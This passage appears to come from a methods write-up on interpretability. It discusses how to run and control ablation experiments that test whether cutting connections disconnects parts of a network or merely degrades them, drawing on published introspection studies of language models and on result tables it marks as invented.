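Canby and colleagues tested six methods on how the language model BERT represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A method that swapped one for the other scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. A closely related method used the same classifiers to erase the property and scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for selectivity. Canby and colleagues suspect that the decoders partly caused the low completeness score. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the decoders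 were never trained on a natural example of the erased state and may have decoded it incorrectly.

The same problem can arise in a cut network, because a decoder trained on the intact network might treat the mean message as strong evidence of a cup on every trial. If it assigned "cup" a probability of 99% each time, completeness would be only 0.02, even though an answer that never changes carries no information about A's current picture. A better measure for this purpose is the decoder's accuracy over equal numbers of cup and ball trials, which would be exactly 0.50.

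The researcher should also train a new decoder on the lesioned network's own states, since information may survive in an unfamiliar form. A simple decoder can miss a message whose meaning reverses depending on B's picture, so it helps to train separate decoders for trials where B shows a cup and trials where B shows a ball.

### A sham lesion with the same content

In the simplest sham lesion, the experimenter changes nothing and asks the model the same questions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told models that someone might have inserted a thought into their activations, and included control trials with no insertion. When a thought was inserted, the best models detected and named it about 20% of the time.

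*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) later showed how much trials without an inserted thought matter. The base version of Gemma3-27B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, claimed to detect an inserted thought in about 40% of runs that had one and 42.3% of runs that did not. The assistant version detected fewer insertions but raised no false alarms.

To test whether swapping messages does harm in itself, which a run with no changes can't show, the researcher resamples every crossing edge from a donor trial that shows different pictures of the same objects. If A's picture shows a blue cup, the donor's might show a white one. This changes the numbers that cross the border but keeps the correct answers the same, so each reader should still score about 0.95 on both items.

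If the scores fall, the swap itself does harm, perhaps because details such as colour conflict with what the rest of the network has computed. Resampling from a donor with a different object would probably do at least as much of this harm, so part of its damage would not come from losing the message.

### A control lesion that does as much damage

The sham tests the procedure, but a real cut disturbs the network more than a sham does. So the researcher needs a control lesion elsewhere that disturbs the network as much as the real cut without crossing the border.

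Lesions with the same number of edges can do different amounts of damage, so matching the number isn't enough for a fair comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit ranked above all of its random sets. This rules out the number of edges as an explanation, but most random edges may do very little. A comparison lesion can also do too much damage. In the smaller model that Park and colleagues studied, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered scores by between 1.5 and 10 points, whereas zeroing the trivia heads as a comparison reduced every score to zero. A comparison lesion that destroys the model is little help in judging whether a milder lesion had a specific effect.

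Nor is it enough to match the size of the change in the activations. Ferrara points out that a random change usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same size, because it mostly affects directions that the model doesn't use. He therefore tried to match the effect on the model's next-word probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the probabilities before and after the change and m is their average, this is

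½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The match was close in one model, at 0.231 for the control and 0.234 for the real intervention. In a second model the control overshot by about 40%, at 0.080 against 0.057. For the other six, Ferrara matched only the size of the change.

In the two-stream network, the researcher could choose random edges within A and within B and move each value part of the way to its replacement:

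new value = original + s × (replacement − original)

The researcher raises s from 0, increasing the damage, until the divergence equals that of the real cut. They should match the two lesions on ordinary captions of other objects, because matching on the cup-and-ball questions would force a match on the scores that should distinguish the lesions. Repeating the control with about 100 random sets of edges would show how much its effects vary.

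### Zero against mean

Comparing zero and mean ablation on the same edges can show whether a breakdown came from losing a message. The argument goes as follows:

1. Mean ablation removes the deviation δ(x) from A's message and keeps the constant μ, while zero ablation removes both.
2. Reports remain coherent under mean ablation, so the network can produce coherent reports without δ(x).
3. Reports become incoherent under zero ablation. The presence of μ is the only difference between the two interventions, so its loss caused the incoherence.
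4. μ is the same on every trial, so it can't tell B which picture A received.

The incoherence therefore came from losing a constant that carried no information about the input. It is evidence of degradation caused by the zeros. B may still be disconnected from A, but the incoherent reports aren't evidence of that.

The massive activations that Sun and colleagues zeroed in LLaMA2-7B are a real example of such a constant. Owen and colleagues found that zeroing massive activations barely affected some other models, so a researcher has to make the comparison in each network.

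The last step holds only for the inputs that were averaged because, as Miller and colleagues note, mean ablation preserves whatever those inputs share. If every trial has a picture in A, μ may give B the information that a picture is present. Adding trials without a picture to the reference set would make that information part of δ(x).

The inference also works in only one direction. If reports fail under both ablations, B may need δ(x), or both replacement values may be harmful. If they fail only under the mean, the mean may be acting as a misleading input to B. Coherent reports under the mean may also depend on a backup that was inactive before the cut, since networks often compensate for damage this way.

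### Wrong reports that follow the donor

Resample ablation gives B a message about the donor's picture, so the researcher can score B's answers about A's picture twice, once against the picture A received and once against the donor's. In half of the trials, the donor's picture shows the same object as A's and the two scores are the same, so the researcher looks only at the trials where the objects differ.

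Suppose A received a picture of a cup, the donor shows a ball, and B's reader answers "ball" in 95% of such trials, matching its accuracy about A's picture before the lesion. The reader must have received the donor's message, interpreted it correctly and produced the matching answer, so it still works and its wrong answers come from the substituted message. If it answers "ball" in only half of the trials, either the reader is damaged or it isn't using the message. If it still answers "cup" in 95%, A's information reaches it by another route.

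Using more objects makes the result clearer. With ten objects, a reader that guesses will name the donor's object only 10% of the time.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, added a vector to the activations at one of ten labelled tokens and asked three language models to name the changed token or answer "none". The models named the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten.

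Two small groups of attention heads controlled the answer. "Gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a change at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the token. Zou and colleagues then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the change at one token, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the change at another. The model usually named the token changed in the run that supplied the router heads' outputs.

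This wrong answer accurately reported what the router heads had received, so the reporting mechanism was working. The experiment also shows that different components can control different aspects of one report. When Zou and colleagues restored the gate heads to their values from an unchanged run, the models reported fewer changes even though the router heads still had the location. Both groups of heads contribute to a single answer, so the result is not evidence for two reporting systems.

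In the two-stream network, donor tracking also confirms that the edges normally carried the message. If swapping the messages had no effect on B's answers, mean-ablating the same edges could not have disconnected anything those answers depended on.

### Fitting the optimal constant on other data

An optimal constant is useful as a second cut because it does less damage than a mean. But the search for it can produce the result the researcher hopes for. Suppose 60% of the pictures in A show cups. If the search uses B's answers about A's picture, it may find a constant that makes B always say "cup". B would then be right in 60% of trials without receiving information from A.

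A search that rewards agreement between the two readers would be worse, because coherence after the cut would then show only that the search had succeeded. The researcher should fit the constant on data other than the reports under test.

Li and Janson took this precaution in their experiment on factual recall, fitting the constant on 60% of the prompts and testing it on the remaining 40%. That guards against a constant that suits particular prompts, but both sets contained the same kind of question. In the two-stream network, the researcher could fit the constant on captions of dogs and trees and leave out cups and balls. Even then, the researcher should use a decoder to check for any route from A that the constant may have opened.

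### Invented results that support a verdict

The following results are invented. Each score comes from 1,000 trials. The two readers' scores are so similar that one column can represent both.

| Run | Own item | Other's item | Decoder for the other's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cut with zeros | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cut with means | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Cut with optimal constants | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
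| Cut with resampled messages | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sham, same objects | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Control lesion, matched to the cut with means | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

When scored against the donor's picture, the readers' answers about the other's item after resampling are right 94% of the time.

With zeros alone, the researcher would have seen two readers that were disconnected and also much worse at their own items. The cut with means removes the same messages but lowers own-item scores by only one point, so nearly all of the own-item damage under zeros came from losing the constant. The donor scores show that both readers still work and normally use these edges. The sham shows that swapping messages does almost no harm. The control lesion changes the network's output as much as the cut with means does, but it lowers both scores and leaves the score on the other reader's item well above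 chance.

The remaining requirement is that each part's internal states are ordinary. Resampling uses only signals that occur naturally between the parts, and its scores match those from means and optimal constants, so unusual internal states are unlikely to explain the pattern. If the activations within each part also stay close to natural combinations, the ablation has disconnected the parts without degrading them.

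A score of 0.51 doesn't prove that nothing crosses. Ferrara deals with this problem by calculating how large an effect the data still allow. For an accuracy, the upper limit on the advantage over guessing is

accuracy − 0.5 + 1.645 × standard error

With 1,000 trials the standard error is about 0.016, so the researcher can conclude at the 5% level that any information crossing the border improves the answers by less than 3.6 percentage points. Ferrara had 11,216 pairs of runs and could set a tighter limit of 0.15 points on his own measure.

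The rate of contradiction again does not help distinguish disconnection from degradation. If errors are independent, it is 49% after mean ablation and 50% after zero ablation.

### Invented results that stay undecided

A second invented network gives these results:

| Run | Own item | Other's item | Decoder for the other's item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Cut with zeros | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
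| Cut with means | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Cut with optimal constants | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Cut with resampled messages | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Sham, same objects | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Control lesion, matched to the cut with means | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Here the answers about the other's item after resampling match the donor's picture 63% of the time.

The cut with means lowers the score on the other's item much more than the score on the reader's own, which suggests a disconnection. But the decoder still identifies the other's picture in 66% of trials, so the cut is incomplete. The control lesion produces a similar gap without cutting any crossing edges, probably because information about the other's item passes through more steps. The sham also lowers both scores, so swapping messages hurts performance even when they contain the right answer.

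The results are less clear when optimal constants replace the means. The score on own items rises by 10 points, so the means evidently did some unnecessary damage, but the score on the other's item also rises by 11 points. The constants may have opened a backup route, or the researcher may have missed an existing route that works better when the readers are less disturbed.

These figures fit both partial disconnection and general degradation, and more trials would not distinguish between them. The researcher has to find the remaining route, choose donors that resemble the current pictures more closely, and repeat the test. If the scores then move towards 0.95 and 0.50, the lesion can disconnect the parts cleanly. If the score for the reader's own item stays near 0.80 however the researcher makes the cut, each part has lost something it needs for its own task.

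### Controls in published experiments

Ferrara used the fullest set of controls. He included runs with no change, a decoder, and an observer that saw only the visible text and guessed whether he had altered the model. He also trained one model to report his interventions, and it identified all 100 altered runs with no false alarms in 100 unaltered ones. His method could therefore have detected this ability in the other models if they had it. But he matched the damage closely in only one of the eight models, and he tested whether models notice a change, not whether two parts can still communicate.

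His results also give a reason for caution when using two kinds of answer, because two outputs of one model can differ in how sensitive they are to the same disturbance. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer on every usable trial, but its stated confidence was lower when he had altered it, with a score of 0.647 where chance is 0.5.

Other experiments used some of these controls. Phua used noise and permuted values and checked for leaks around the workspace, but did not use mean ablation, score the permuted signals against the trials they came from, or compare the lesion with an equally damaging one elsewhere. Li and Subramani repeated their ablations with averages and matched their random lesions in the number and type of parts, but not in damage. Zou and colleagues compared their gate heads with equal numbers of random heads and their inserted vectors with random ones of equal size, but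 also did not match the damage. The Anthropic study of verbalizable representations controlled for the size of some disturbances and the number of heads, but had no control that used averages.

None of these experiments used a sham lesion with the same content, and none gave two readers separate items and tested each reader on both. Networks built with two halves come closer to the imagined model. *Inhibitory Cross-Talk Enables Functional Lateralization in Attention-Coupled Latent Memory* (2026) describes a memory system with two banks. In a "split-brain" version with no communication between them, each bank specialised completely in its own kind of data. This shows that two banks can work separately, but not what happens when a researcher cuts a connection the system relies on, because this version was built without one.

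*Left/Right Brain, human motor control and the implications for robotics* (2024) describes lesions to a network with two hemispheres, including one that cuts all communication between them. Some of the other lesions block a hemisphere's input but still let its fixed constants pass through as a "default signal", much as mean ablation does. The lesioned networks performed so badly that the researchers retrained the output layer before testing them. Retraining may have repaired damage caused by the missing signals, but because it changed the output layer, the results can't show how well the original layer worked after the cut.
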